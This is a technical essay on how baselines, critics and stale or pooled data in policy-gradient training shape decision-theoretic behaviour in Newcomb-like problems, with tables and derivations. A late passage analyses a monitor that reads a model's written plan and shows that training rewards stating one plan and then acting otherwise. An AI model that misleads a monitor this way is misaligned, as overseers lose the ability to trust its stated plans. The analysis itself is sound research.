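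Condition 4 matters for newer algorithms. The method in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the update by the number of successful samples. That number depends on every sample in the batch, so the paper uses the plain average of the scores, whose expected value is zero, as a control variate instead of relying on the standard baseline argument.

### Three baselines in Newcomb's problem

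The table below adds two baselines to the earlier REINFORCE example at p = 0.5. Each entry is a step in the log-odds of one-boxing, so a negative step makes two-boxing more likely.

| Outcome | Reward | No baseline | Baseline of 7.5 | Baseline of 12.5 if the box is full, 2.5 if empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-box, box full | 10 | +5 | +1.25 | −1.25 |
| One-box, box empty | 0 | 0 | −3.75 | −1.25 |
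| Two-box, box full | 15 | −7.5 | −3.75 | −1.25 |
| Two-box, box empty | 5 | −2.5 | +1.25 | −1.25 |
| Average step | | −1.25 | −1.25 | −1.25 |
| Variance of the step | | 20.3 | 6.25 | 0 |

The constant 7.5 is the agent's average reward and, at this value of p, the best constant baseline. The last column uses the average reward for the box the agent actually faces. This baseline meets condition 2 because the predictor makes her own random draw.

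Without a baseline, it would take 52 trials for the average step to be two standard errors from zero. The constant baseline reduces this to 16 trials, and the box-aware baseline to one.

The box-aware baseline looks like causal decision theory because it compares the two actions while holding the contents of the box fixed. But the average step was already −1.25 with no baseline, so the baseline isn't what makes the training causal. It removes all of the noise around that average, which makes the causal direction reliable. The bias is unchanged, since the true gradient of average reward at this point is +1.25.

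The constant baseline also doesn't affect the correlation between action and box, which still determines the direction of the average update. If the predictor responded to the action itself and predicted it correctly 90% of the time, the same update with the same baseline would average +0.75, towards one-boxing.

### Do richer environments reinforce the policies found in them?

Some people suspect that raw rewards push training towards cooperation and that subtracting a baseline removes this push. A commenter on *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* asked why the training reinforced each sample by its difference from the group's average instead of by its raw score, suggesting that this makes "everyone cooperates" look the same as "everyone defects".

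Subtracting a baseline changes the step each outcome produces but not the average step, as the twin table shows. When p = 0.5 and the copy draws its action separately, raw rewards give four different steps. Mutual cooperation moves the agent 0.5 towards cooperating, mutual defection doesn't move it, cooperating with a defector moves it 0.5 towards defecting, and defecting against a cooperator moves it 1 towards defecting. Counting steps towards cooperating as positive, the average is −0.25. If we subtract the average reward of 0.5, mutual cooperation and mutual defection each produce a step of +0.25, each mismatched outcome produces −0.75, and the average is still −0.25. As the reply in the thread put it, "you can't increase both P(A) and P(¬A)", so reinforcing every sampled action only adds noise.

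A more elaborate version of the suspicion appears in a comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The commenter imagines training an agent on many variants of the twin prisoner's dilemma. In each variant, the twin's chance of cooperating is a weighted average of the agent's own chance and a coin flip, and the agent knows the weights. Suppose the agent nearly always cooperates in some variants and nearly always defects in others. At least for some weightings, it will get more reward in the variants where it cooperates, because its twin is more likely to cooperate there. The commenter argues that, without a baseline, this difference in reward would encourage the policies that go with the higher-reward variants, and that a value function (a critic that predicts the average reward in each situation) would remove the effect.

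The commenter adds that this sounds like the baseline introducing bias, and is right to be puzzled. A baseline that meets the conditions above could remove the effect only by changing the average update, which the proof rules out. So either the set-up breaks one of the conditions or there is no average effect to remove.

We can check with two variants, neither of which uses a baseline. In the first, the twin is an exact copy. In the second, the twin's chance of cooperating is a weighted average of the agent's own chance (weight three-quarters) and 50% (weight one-quarter). The agent cooperates 90% of the time in the first variant and 10% in the second, and a single shared parameter raises or lowers the log-odds of cooperating in both.

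| | Exact copy | Three-quarters copy |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 90% | 10% |
| Twin cooperates | 90% | 20% |
| Agent's average reward | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Contribution to the average step from cooperating | +0.072 | −0.054 |
| Contribution to the average step from defecting | −0.162 | −0.036 |
| Average step | −0.09 | −0.09 |

The exact-copy variant pays three times as much, yet both variants push the shared parameter towards defection by exactly the same amount.

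This isn't an accident of the numbers. If the twin cooperates with probability q, the agent's average reward is 2q, minus 1 if it cooperates. The richness of the environment is all in the 2q, which is the same for both actions. Within each variant it acts like a constant added to the reward, and so it multiplies a sum of gradients that equals zero. That sum is zero for every parameter, including a parameter that affects behaviour in many variants at once, because the agent's probabilities add up to one in each variant separately. What remains is

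average update = −∇(average probability of cooperating across variants)

provided that the parameters don't affect how often each variant comes up. A small enough step in this direction can't raise the average rate of cooperation, however the network shares its parameters. Cooperation could still rise in one particular variant, if the changes that lower it elsewhere happen to raise it there. That would be a side effect of the sharing, and a baseline wouldn't alter it on average either.

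The same formula extends an argument from the Kimi discussion to shared parameters. Someone there suggested showing the agent a random string before the prediction, so that its probability of one-boxing would vary between strings. The respondent showed that REINFORCE still moves towards two-boxing if each string has its own parameter, and guessed that a large network would behave similarly. With shared parameters, the average update in the Newcomb table is −5 times the gradient of the average probability of one-boxing, so average one-boxing still falls.

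The commenter on Redwood's blog is right about what a typical trial looks like. In the exact-copy variant, the agent cooperates nine times out of ten, and each of those trials moves it towards cooperating by 0.08 on average. Each of the remaining trials moves it towards defecting by 1.62 on average. If a short run happens to contain no defections, the agent will probably become more cooperative. Subtracting the average reward of 0.9 changes the average effect of a cooperative trial from +0.08 to −0.01. The baseline therefore does remove the tendency of positive rewards to make whichever action was sampled more likely, which Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, call committal behaviour. This tendency can affect a finite run, but it isn't a preference for cooperation, because an agent that nearly always defected and earned positive rewards would become more set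 on defecting in the same way.

The comment's extreme case, a completely deterministic policy, produces no update. An action taken with certainty has a score of zero, so even a very large reward would leave the parameters unchanged.

Comparing environments also provides information. If an exact copy of a cooperative agent earns more reward than an exact copy of an uncooperative one, that is evidence that the cooperative policy is better. But only a learner that compares whole policies, as evolution strategies do, can use this evidence.

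### Does PPO train evidential agents?

One commenter in the Kimi discussion asserted that GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) "definitely creates CDT" in the limit, whereas PPO (proximal policy optimisation) creates EDT. GRPO draws several samples for the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. PPO usually gets its baseline from a learned critic, and it limits how far each update can move the policy.

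The reply used REINFORCE as a stand-in for PPO, on the grounds that PPO differs mostly in how it reweights and clips samples. With the weights fixed, the agent's move is uncorrelated with its twin's, so the average update favours defection however many games it uses.

This seems right, and the cancellation proof shows why the choice of baseline shouldn't matter. PPO's critic normally predicts before the action, using information that meets condition 2. GRPO's group average breaks condition 3, because it includes the sample's own reward. But if each sample faces a separately drawn opponent, this only shrinks the average step, to 15/16 of its size in a group of 16. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* notes that PPO reduces to REINFORCE when all the data come from the current policy. It names GRPO as the exception, because GRPO also divides by the spread of the rewards.

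The original commenter then changed their argument. They said that in the REINFORCE example, the process that computes the update effectively has access to the agent's probability of cooperating, which gives it a "tickle defence", a term from the philosophical debate about EDT. If an agent can already feel the inclination (the tickle) that the predictor detected, its choice provides no further evidence about the prediction, so EDT recommends two-boxing, as CDT does. On this view, PPO is still evidential, but it has information that makes EDT and CDT agree. The person who had replied suspected that the disagreement was now about terminology and asked for a game in which PPO would do something that CDT wouldn't, but the thread doesn't include one.

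Training would favour one-boxing in one case, but because of the reward rather than the baseline. Suppose an AI evaluator sees the agent's action and scores it by the payoff the evaluator expects. The evaluator may well expect more from an agent that has just one-boxed. A comment in the forum discussion *language models can be utility maximising agents* describes essentially this arrangement. In it, a model learns to predict utility from actions, and a second procedure finds the action with the highest prediction. The comment likens this to the "EDT overseer" in Oesterheld's *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (2019), who rewards actions rather than outcomes.

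Whether such an evaluator favours one-boxing depends on how much it already knows about the agent. A footnote in the Kimi note works this out for an agent that is unsure of its own probabilities, and the same calculation applies to an outside evaluator. In the Newcomb table, the expected payoffs are:

| What the evaluator believes about p | Expected payoff after one-boxing | Expected payoff after two-boxing |
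|---|---|---|
| Either 0 or 1, equally likely | 10 | 5 |
| Anything from 0 to 1, equally likely | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| Exactly 0.5 | 5 | 10 |

In the first row, one action reveals the whole policy, so the evaluator rewards one-boxing. In the last row, the action reveals nothing new. If the evaluator's distribution over p has a mean of 0.5, its scores switch from favouring one-boxing to favouring two-boxing when the variance falls below 0.125, halfway between 0.25 in the first row and zero in the last. An evaluator that kept learning from real outcomes would presumably estimate p quite accurately, and its scores would then favour two-boxing.

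With these scores, REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO would all train the policy towards one-boxing in the first row and towards two-boxing in the other two. The commenter who started the dispute eventually accepted that PPO behaves like CDT when the reward comes directly from the game: "If you have the payoff matrix yes it's CDT."

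## What happens when the critic sees something correlated with the action?

In the earlier Newcomb examples, the predictor made her own random draw, so for a given p the contents of the box were independent of the agent's action. A critic could therefore see the contents without changing the average update. If the predictor tracks the action itself, the contents are correlated with the action, and the same critic can reverse the direction of learning.

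### A predictor with the agent's random numbers

A program that picks an action "at random" usually takes the next number from a pseudo-random generator. Anyone who starts the same generator from the same seed gets the same number, so a predictor with the agent's program and seed can work out both p and the action. We call this *shared randomness*. Suppose she predicts the action correctly 90% of the time and p = 0.5. In the table below, positive steps make one-boxing more likely.

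| Outcome | Probability | Reward | No baseline | Baseline of 7.5 | Critic that sees the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-box, box full | 45% | 10 | +5 | +1.25 | −0.25 |
| One-box, box empty | 5% | 0 | 0 | −3.75 | −2.25 |
| Two-box, box full | 5% | 15 | −7.5 | −3.75 | −2.25 |
| Two-box, box empty | 45% | 5 | −2.5 | +1.25 | −0.25 |
| Average step | | | +0.75 | +0.75 | −0.45 |
| Variance of the step | | | 16.3 | 2.25 | 0.36 |

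The critic in the last column has learned the average reward for each box. A full box averages 10.5, because nine out of ten agents who face one take only that box and get 10, while the tenth gets 15. An empty box averages 4.5.

The average step of +0.75 is also the true gradient. When the predictor's accuracy is fixed, the average reward for each action no longer depends on p, so the policy term is zero and plain REINFORCE is correct. Adding the critic makes the average step point the wrong way, but it also makes the update much less noisy, so an engineer who chose critics by their variance would pick this one. The average step takes 16 trials to be two standard errors from zero with the constant baseline, and 8 with the critic.

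The size of the problem depends on the predictor's accuracy. These are the average steps at p = 0.5:

| Predictor's accuracy | No baseline, or a constant one | Critic that sees the box |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.25 | −1.25 |
| 75% | 0 | −0.94 |
| 90% | +0.75 | −0.45 |
| 99% | +1.20 | −0.05 |
| 100% | +1.25 | 0 |

The right-hand column is −5 times the variance of the action given the box's contents, so it is never positive. With a perfect predictor, this variance is zero. The box is full whenever the agent one-boxes, which earns exactly 10, and empty whenever it two-boxes, which earns exactly 5. The critic therefore predicts each reward perfectly, every advantage is zero, and the agent stays at p = 0.5 with an average reward of 7.5, although it could earn 10.

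The twin prisoner's dilemma works the same way. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog imagined fixing the randomness so that two copies always choose the same action, and predicted that they would not learn to behave as CDT recommends. The prediction is right if there is no baseline. Cooperating always earns 1 and defecting always earns 0, so the average step is p(1 − p) towards cooperating, where p is the probability of cooperating. But a critic that sees the copy's move reduces the average step to zero.

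### Why the baseline no longer cancels

A baseline leaves the average update unchanged only if it is independent of the sampled action, given the policy and the state. Here the critic's prediction averages 9.9 after one-boxing and 5.1 after two-boxing. This difference of 4.8, multiplied by p(1 − p) = 0.25, lowers the average update by 1.2, from +0.75 to −0.45.

The agent's action did not cause this difference, because the predictor sealed the box first. But the seed influenced both the action and the prediction, and that correlation is enough to make the proof fail.

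### The tickle defence

In the tickle defence from the dispute over PPO, an agent already feels the inclination (the "tickle") that the predictor detected, so its choice gives it no further evidence about what is in the box. The tickle *screens off* the action from the prediction. Among agents with the same tickle, those who two-box get 5 more than those who one-box.

The critic does the same thing when it compares each reward with the average reward for that box. This removes the difference between full and empty boxes, leaving the 5 that two-boxing adds.

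What counts as a tickle depends on how the predictor works. If she makes a separate draw, knowing p is enough, because the action then carries no further information about her prediction. If she shares the agent's draw, an agent that knows p is 0.5 still learns from its action how the draw came out. Only knowing the draw or the contents of the box would screen this off. A critic that takes p as input is therefore harmless in both cases, but one that takes the contents as input is harmless only when the draws are separate.

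In the tickle defence the agent has the extra information, but here only the critic does. An evidential decision theorist who couldn't see into the box and had no tickle would one-box against a 90% predictor. Training with this critic would still turn such an agent into a two-boxer, because the critic uses information the agent never had.

The defence also has trouble with perfect predictors. If the tickle completely determines the action, everyone with that tickle acts the same way, so there are no different actions to compare. The critic's signal disappears at 100% accuracy for the same reason.

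### Rewards that came before the action

The same problem can arise without any critic. In a multi-step task, the simplest form of REINFORCE multiplies the score of every action by the full return, the total reward for the episode. Most implementations instead use *reward-to-go*, which counts only rewards that arrive after the action. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber et al., 2020) gives the usual reason: an action can affect only what comes later, so there is no point in crediting it with earlier rewards.

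Dropping the earlier rewards is the same as subtracting their sum as a baseline. In an ordinary environment, those rewards are already fixed when the agent draws its action and are independent of that draw, so dropping them reduces noise in the gradient estimate without changing its average.

Parfit's hitchhiker shows how this can fail. An agent is stranded in the desert, and a driver offers it a lift to the city only if she predicts that it will pay her on arrival. Suppose rescue is worth 10, paying costs 1, and the agent's policy pays with probability p. If the driver knows the agent's random seed, she can predict its action exactly, so she never rescues an agent that would refuse to pay.

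The agent reaches the city with probability p and always pays there, for a total return of 9. The score for paying is 1 − p, so with full returns the average update is +9p(1 − p). An agent that would have refused stays in the desert, earns nothing and never makes the choice, so it produces no update. With reward-to-go, the 10 for the rescue doesn't count because it came before the choice. Only the −1 for paying remains, so the average update is −p(1 − p). If we also add a critic that predicts the return from the city onward, it learns to predict −1, because every agent that gets there pays. The advantage is then zero, and so is the update.

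| Average update on paying | Driver makes a separate draw | Driver shares the agent's draw |
|---|---|---|
| Full returns | −p²(1 − p) | +9p(1 − p) |
| Reward-to-go | −p²(1 − p) | −p(1 − p) |
| Reward-to-go with a critic that starts in the city | −p²(1 − p) | 0 |
| True gradient | (10 − 2p) · p(1 − p) | 9p(1 − p) |

In the left-hand column, the driver knows only p and rescues the agent with that probability. All three methods give the same wrong gradient because they miss the policy term. In the right-hand column, only full returns give the true gradient.

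The cancellation fails because the policy pays with probability p, but every agent who reaches the city pays, so the score there averages 1 − p instead of zero. Anything we subtract from the return in the city is multiplied by that average, so it changes the update. Subtracting the 10 for the rescue changes the update from 9p(1 − p) to −p(1 − p), and then subtracting the critic's value of −1 brings it to zero. Even a constant baseline has an effect. If we subtract the average return, 9p, from the full return in the city, the update shrinks to 9p(1 − p)².

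These updates correspond to different positions in decision theory. CDT recommends refusing to pay once in the city. EDT does too, as a commenter on *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* points out, because an agent that knows it has escaped gets no further good news from paying. UDT recommends paying. Another commenter wondered whether returning to full returns, once the convention for REINFORCE, might give "game-level updatelessness". In this example, it does so only when the driver shares the agent's draw.

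For language models, the choice between full returns and reward-to-go often makes no difference. Jang (2026), in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, notes that training usually gives one score at the end, such as whether the code passed its tests. All the reward then comes after every word, so the two methods are identical. If the hitchhiker's environment gave the 9 only at the end, reward-to-go would also give +9p(1 − p). Moving a reward from before a choice to after it would not change the average update in an ordinary environment, but in the hitchhiker's environment it determines whether the agent learns to pay.

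### Baselines that use the action on purpose

The usual way to keep an action-dependent baseline from biasing the update is to add back a correction term equal to the average amount the subtraction removes. The update stays unbiased only if the correction matches that average exactly.

In some of the code that Tucker and colleagues examined, the correction term didn't match the main term. The code for one method, Q-Prop, divided only the main term by the spread of the advantages in the batch. When Tucker and colleagues rescaled both terms, Q-Prop did no better than TRPO, a standard algorithm without the action-dependent baseline. Another group had reported that its baseline cut variance by as much as six orders of magnitude, but its comparison used a poorly fitted value function. Adding an ordinary state-dependent baseline reduced the variance about as much.

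That group's code also fitted the baseline to a batch of data and then used it on the same batch, which lets the baseline depend on the rewards it is supposed to be independent of. A flexible enough network can memorise the batch and shrink the learning signal to zero, as the critic did with the perfect predictor.

Tucker and colleagues also explain why there was so little to gain. The noise in an update comes from which states the agent visits, which action it draws, and what happens afterwards. An action-dependent baseline reduces only the noise from the draw of the action. On a simulated humanoid benchmark, measured with ordinary returns, what happened afterwards added much more noise than the draw of the action did.

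The bias did not always hurt performance. The biased version of Q-Prop beat the unbiased one on two control tasks, and a biased method that fitted its baseline to the current batch did best on the humanoid task but was unstable on another. In those tasks, a distorted average step could still point in a useful direction, but in Newcomb's problem with a 90% predictor, the distortion reverses the step's sign.

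### Separating skill from luck

A *hindsight baseline* uses information that arrives after the action. Mesnard and colleagues motivate it with a story about Alice, who plays football badly with children she has just met, but wins because her teammate Megan is very good. Ordinary REINFORCE would reinforce everything Alice did. A baseline that took Megan's skill into account would have expected the win, and Alice's mistakes would get almost no credit. This is legitimate because Megan's skill has nothing to do with how Alice played. (If Megan were a copy of Alice using the same random numbers, her performance would be informative about Alice's choices, and the argument would fail.)

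Mesnard and colleagues prove that a hindsight baseline leaves the average update unchanged if the information it uses is independent of the action, given what the agent knew. If the information is not independent, we can correct for this by multiplying the baseline by π(a)/P(a | information), the probability that the policy gave to the action divided by the probability of that action given the extra information.

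We can apply this correction to the 90% predictor. The policy one-boxes half the time, but 90% of the agents who face a full box one-box. With a full box, the corrected baseline is therefore 10.5 × 0.5/0.9, or about 5.8, for one-boxing and 10.5 × 0.5/0.1, or 52.5, for two-boxing. The average step returns to +0.75, consistent with the theorem. But its variance is 26, higher than the 16.3 with no baseline, because the rare mismatches now produce very large steps. With a perfect predictor, the correction would require dividing by zero, and the theorem excludes this case.

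The method that Mesnard and colleagues recommend avoids the correction by removing information about the action from the baseline. One network summarises the episode to help predict the return. A second network predicts the action from this summary, and the training penalty grows as this prediction moves away from the policy's own probabilities. In Newcomb's problem with shared randomness, a strong enough penalty should keep information about the box's contents out of the baseline and restore the step of +0.75.

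The penalty has to be strong. In one experiment, the agent saw a number from −10 to 10 and had to choose the same number, with random noise added to its reward. It then received feedback that mixed the number, its choice and the noise. A baseline that used this feedback without restriction would account for the whole reward, so the agent would learn nothing, which the paper compares to learned helplessness. With the penalty, the method worked well at noise levels that ruined ordinary REINFORCE. Performance fell sharply when the researchers weakened the penalty. Even at full strength, the penalty let through a little information about the action. This made the method slightly worse when there was hardly any noise, because it attributed part of the agent's own success to chance.

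*Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) introduced an earlier approach, which estimates how relevant an action was to an outcome that has already happened. It relies heavily on a learned estimate of P(a | outcome). In Mesnard and colleagues' tests, an agent had to pick up a key long before it could open a door. The earlier methods struggled even in the low-noise version, which an ordinary actor-critic solved perfectly.

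### The counterfactual baseline in COMA

*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) proposes COMA, a method for training teams of agents using a critic that sees every agent's action. To judge one agent's action, COMA keeps the other agents' actions fixed and averages the critic's estimates over the actions this agent could have taken, weighted by the agent's own policy. It subtracts that average from the critic's estimate for the action the agent took. CDT also evaluates a choice by varying the agent's own action while holding everything else fixed.

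The proof that this baseline adds no bias relies on the team's joint policy being a product of independent policies, which means that each agent samples its action independently. When that is true, the baseline works well. In Foerster and colleagues' experiments with small teams of units in the video game StarCraft, replacing an ordinary value baseline with the counterfactual one raised the average win rate by 4 to 10 percentage points on four maps.

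The assumption fails under shared randomness. Suppose we treat the Newcomb predictor as the other agent. At p = 0.5, the counterfactual baseline is 12.5 for a full box and 2.5 for an empty one. The predictor's accuracy doesn't change these values, because the baseline uses the policy's probabilities instead of the actions that occurred with each box. Every trial then produces a step of −1.25, so even when the predictor is never wrong, the agent learns to two-box just as fast as if the predictor had made a separate draw.

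COMA was designed for teams that share one reward, where one might expect this to be harmless. It isn't always. Take the coordination game from earlier, in which both players get 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and nothing if they differ. Suppose they share a random draw and so always match. Their average reward is 1 + p, where p is the probability of *a*, so they should always choose *a*. But if the critic knows the payoffs, the average update with the counterfactual baseline is

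p(1 − p)(2 − 3p)

which turns negative once p exceeds 2/3. When both players choose *b*, the baseline gives each of them credit for not having spoiled the match by choosing *a* alone, which could never have happened. Training therefore settles at p = 2/3, with an average reward of 1.67 instead of 2.

### Which critics are safe?

These cases suggest a test for whether a baseline adds bias. It adds none if conditioning on the critic's inputs always leaves each action's probability at the value the policy assigned. The contents of the box fail this test when they raise the probability of one-boxing from 50% to 90%. Arriving in the city also fails, because it raises the probability of paying from p to 1. An engineer could run the test by training a classifier to predict actions from the critic's inputs and checking whether it predicts them better than the policy's own probabilities do.

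Language models trained with PPO usually have a critic that predicts the final reward from the text so far. Such a critic passes the test, even if the text states an intention. Suppose a model first writes a plan, chosen by a fair coin flip, and then always follows it, against a predictor who is right 90% of the time. The critic predicts 7.5 before the plan, 9 after a plan to one-box and 6 after a plan to two-box. When the model acts, the critic's prediction already accounts for the plan, so the action gets no credit on average. The words that state the plan do get credit, because their baseline is the 7.5 predicted before the plan. Their average update is +0.75 towards planning to one-box.

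The critic can safely read the plan because the policy reads it too, so the probability of the next word already takes the plan into account and the critic adds nothing that would change it. The exception is text from the environment that reveals the model's next draw, such as a message telling the hitchhiker that it has been rescued. A critic that reads text written after a word isn't safe in the same way, since later text often reveals which choice the model made.

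In robotics, critics often receive more information than the policy, because a simulator can supply the exact position of every object during training. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, show that a critic given only the hidden state can bias learning, for a different reason. For example, if an agent must read a sign to learn which exit to take, the state of the building doesn't show whether it has read the sign, so the critic can't accurately predict how well the agent will do. This matters when training uses the critic's predictions in place of later rewards. They also prove that a critic given both the state and the agent's full history avoids the bias.

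Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues (2026) prove in *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* that the state plus the policy's own memory is also enough. They trained a simulated drone to chase another one, and the critic's input included which of four fixed behaviours the other drone was following. Their proof assumes that the action depends on the past only through the policy's memory. If the hidden state included a forecast made with the agent's seed, the state would contain information about the action that the memory doesn't, and the proof would not apply. They also leave for future work the case where the opponent is itself a learning system with a memory.

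### How often do agents share randomness?

Exact sharing is probably rare, because copies of a language model normally sample their words separately, as they did in the Kimi experiment. The commenter on Redwood's blog who proposed fixing the randomness conceded that this departs from typical reinforcement learning and doesn't reflect any real-world practice.

It could still happen by accident if an engineer gave every copy in a simulator the same seed to make runs reproducible, or reused one stored answer as the copy's move to save money. In the table for the perfect predictor, this would change a step of −1.25 to +1.25, and a critic with access to the copy's move would then cancel it.

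Random noise in the weights could have a partial effect. In the discussion of the Kimi note, someone asked what would happen if each sample came from a slightly perturbed model, and another person guessed that this might reinforce one-boxing. Suppose the predictor responds to the perturbed model, and p averages 0.5 across perturbations. If the update uses the unperturbed model's score function, it favours one-boxing on average once the variance of p exceeds 0.125, which would take very large perturbations. If it uses the perturbed model's score function, it still favours two-boxing on average.

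In a more realistic case, the predictor reads the model's reasoning before the model acts, so she knows the outcomes of many of its random draws, though not the last ones. Suppose she is a monitor who fills the box whenever the written plan is to one-box. The plan then has an ordinary causal effect on the box, so training favours writing a plan to one-box. But once the monitor has read the plan, taking both boxes earns 5 more reward, so training also favours ignoring the plan. The policy with the highest reward, 15, is to write a plan to one-box and then take both boxes.

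A critic whose only input is the text so far leaves both of these pressures in place. If the critic also received the monitor's verdict when evaluating the words of the plan, its estimate would already include the higher reward that a full box brings, so the promise would earn no credit. This biased critic would remove the incentive to mislead the monitor, but the model would still learn to take both boxes.

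## What changes when one update pools data from several policies?

The proof that a baseline leaves the average update unchanged assumes that all the data come from one policy, whose score function the update uses. Many training systems break this condition by reusing old data, generating new data with slightly outdated weights, or deliberately adding random noise to the weights. When this happens in Newcomb's problem, the choice of baseline can determine which action the update favours.

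### Two policies in one batch

Suppose half of a batch comes from a policy that one-boxes 90% of the time and half from a policy that does so 10% of the time. Each policy faces its own predictor, who knows that policy's probability and makes a separate draw. With the payoffs in the Newcomb table, the average rewards are:

| | 90% policy | 10% policy | Whole batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one-boxing | 9 | 1 | 8.2 |
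| After two-boxing | 14 | 6 | 6.8 |
| All trials | 9.5 | 5.5 | 7.5 |

Within each policy, two-boxing has a mean reward 5 higher than one-boxing, but across the whole batch, one-boxing's mean is 1.4 higher. This happens because nine out of ten one-boxing trials come from the policy that one-boxes 90% of the time, whose box is usually full, while nine out of ten two-boxing trials come from the policy whose box is usually empty. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

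We can separate the two effects using covariance. If we code one-boxing as 1 and two-boxing as 0, the covariance of action and reward across the batch is the sum of a *within-policy* part and a *between-policy* part.

The within-policy part is the covariance within each policy's own trials, averaged over the policies. For both policies it is −5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = −0.45, which is the action term. The between-policy part is the covariance between a policy's probability of one-boxing and its average reward. The two probabilities are each 0.4 from their mean and the two average rewards are each 2 from theirs, so this part is 0.4 × 2 = +0.80. The total is +0.35.

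The between-policy part is positive because policies that one-box more earn more. Ordinary REINFORCE misses this because each update uses data from only one policy.

Now suppose a learner uses this batch to update its own policy, computing every sample's score function at its own current weights. Its average step depends on the baseline:

| Learner's current probability of one-boxing | No baseline | Pooled baseline (7.5) | Per-policy baseline (9.5 and 5.5) |
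|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +3.35 | +0.35 | −0.45 |
| 50% | +0.35 | +0.35 | −0.45 |
| 90% | −2.65 | +0.35 | −0.45 |

With a pooled baseline, the update keeps both the within-policy and between-policy parts of the covariance and favours one-boxing. A per-policy baseline removes the between-policy part because it compares each trial only with others from the same policy, so the update favours two-boxing.

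With no baseline, the rewards also pull the learner towards the mix of actions in the data, where half the actions are one-boxing. This is committal behaviour again. All the average rewards are positive, so the update makes whatever is in the batch more likely. A learner that one-boxes 90% of the time therefore moves sharply towards two-boxing, for reasons unrelated to the predictor.

These results hold only if the update evaluates the score function at the same weights for all the data. If it used the weights of the policy that generated each sample, the score would average zero within each policy. Any constant baseline, pooled or not, would then have no effect on the average step, which would be −0.45.

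### How different do the policies have to be?

For the Newcomb table, the within-policy part is −5 times the average of p(1 − p), and the between-policy part is +5 times the variance of p across policies. The average of p(1 − p) and the variance of p add up to the total variance of the action. A pooled baseline therefore favours one-boxing exactly when differences between policies explain more than half of the action's variance. In the example, they explain 0.16 out of 0.25, or 64%. With two equally common policies placed symmetrically around 50%, the pooled baseline favours one-boxing when their probabilities are further apart than about 15% and 85%.

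*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* gives the same threshold in its footnote on agents unsure of their own probabilities. EDT recommends cooperating with a twin only if this uncertainty explains more than half of the variance in the agent's action. EDT is indifferent if the uncertainty follows the Jeffreys prior, a particular U-shaped distribution.

The match arises because an agent that is unsure of its own policy is in the same position as someone who draws a trial from the mixed batch without knowing which policy produced it. For both, the action is evidence about the policy, which in turn is evidence about the box. A per-policy baseline supplies the missing policy label, much as the tickle does in the tickle defence.

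The threshold of one half is specific to these payoffs. If the opaque box can hold M and the transparent box holds c, the pooled update favours one-boxing when differences between policies explain more than c/M of the action's variance. With the traditional $1,000,000 and $1,000, the threshold is one in a thousand, and two policies that one-box 48% and 52% of the time would differ enough to exceed it. The size of the prize can therefore change the direction of the pooled update, although it had no effect on the direction of REINFORCE with a single policy.

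A commenter on the Kimi note compared the problem to natural selection. Within one population, defectors do better than cooperators, but a population with more cooperators does better than one with fewer. The commenter asked whether there were theoretical reasons to expect one effect to be stronger. The split shows that, for a single update, selection between policies is stronger if the policies differ enough relative to the randomness within each.

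### Slightly stale samples

Language model training now often mixes data from several versions of a policy. In *asynchronous* training, one set of machines generates answers while another updates the weights, so some answers come from an older version than the one being trained. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a group of open-source models, describes two arrangements. In one, every answer is at most one version behind. In the other, the weights can change partway through an answer, and the rest is generated with the new weights.

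If successive versions differ only slightly, there is very little between-policy variation. Suppose two versions one-box 50% and 52% of the time. With the payoffs in the Newcomb table, the between-policy part is +0.0005 and the within-policy part is −1.25, so even a pooled baseline would favour two-boxing.

Asynchronous systems also correct for the mismatch by multiplying each sample's contribution by an *importance ratio*, the probability that the current policy gives to the action divided by the probability that the generating policy gave it. *COPC* (2026) gives the usual objective, which combines this ratio with a limit on its effect. In *K2-Horizon*, the ratio for each token (a word or part of a word) uses the policy version that generated that token, so an answer that spans two versions needs no special treatment.

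Exact ratios remove the baseline's effect on the average step. In the earlier batch from the 90% and 10% policies, if the learner currently one-boxes half the time, a one-boxing trial from the 10% policy counts 0.5/0.1 = 5 times, while one from the 90% policy counts 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56 times. After this reweighting, the two policies contribute equally to the one-boxing trials, so one-boxing no longer indicates which policy produced the trial. The average step is −1.25 with either baseline or with none.

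The ratio corrects only for the learner's actions, not for the predictor, who filled the boxes for the old policies. In the Newcomb table this doesn't distort the action term, since two-boxing yields 5 more whichever policy the boxes were filled for. In a problem where the advantage of an action depends on what others expect, stale data would give the action term for the environment as it was under the old policies.

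How a system forms its groups matters if the ratios are missing or limited. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses a system in which all the answers in a group come from one version of the policy, although different groups in a batch may come from different versions. Each group's average reward is then a baseline for a single policy. The objective in *DORA* (2026) allows answers in the same group to come from different versions, within a limit on the versions' age, so the group average can pool rewards from several policies.

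A baseline can also pool rewards from earlier policies when every sample in the update comes from the current one. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) lists several baselines that researchers use for language models, including the average reward of other answers to the same prompt, a learned value, and statistics kept for each prompt over time. A running average of a prompt's rewards mixes results from many versions of the policy. But it is fixed before the current policy generates its samples, so it cancels out of the expected gradient as usual.

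### Critics trained on old data

Pooling lasts longer when a critic learns from stored data. An *action-value critic* estimates the reward that follows each action. If we train it on the mixed batch without giving it the policy that produced each trial, it estimates 8.2 for one-boxing and 6.8 for two-boxing.

In a 2018 note on learning from past success, Oesterheld described this kind of evaluation as evidential, because the critic gives a higher value to the action that has coincided with higher rewards. This is consistent with Bell and colleagues' theorem that value-based learners can settle only on ratifiable policies, because the theorem assumes that the value estimates become accurate once the policy settles. Here, the critic's estimates accurately reflect the combined history of several policies, but they are wrong about what any one of those policies would earn by switching actions.

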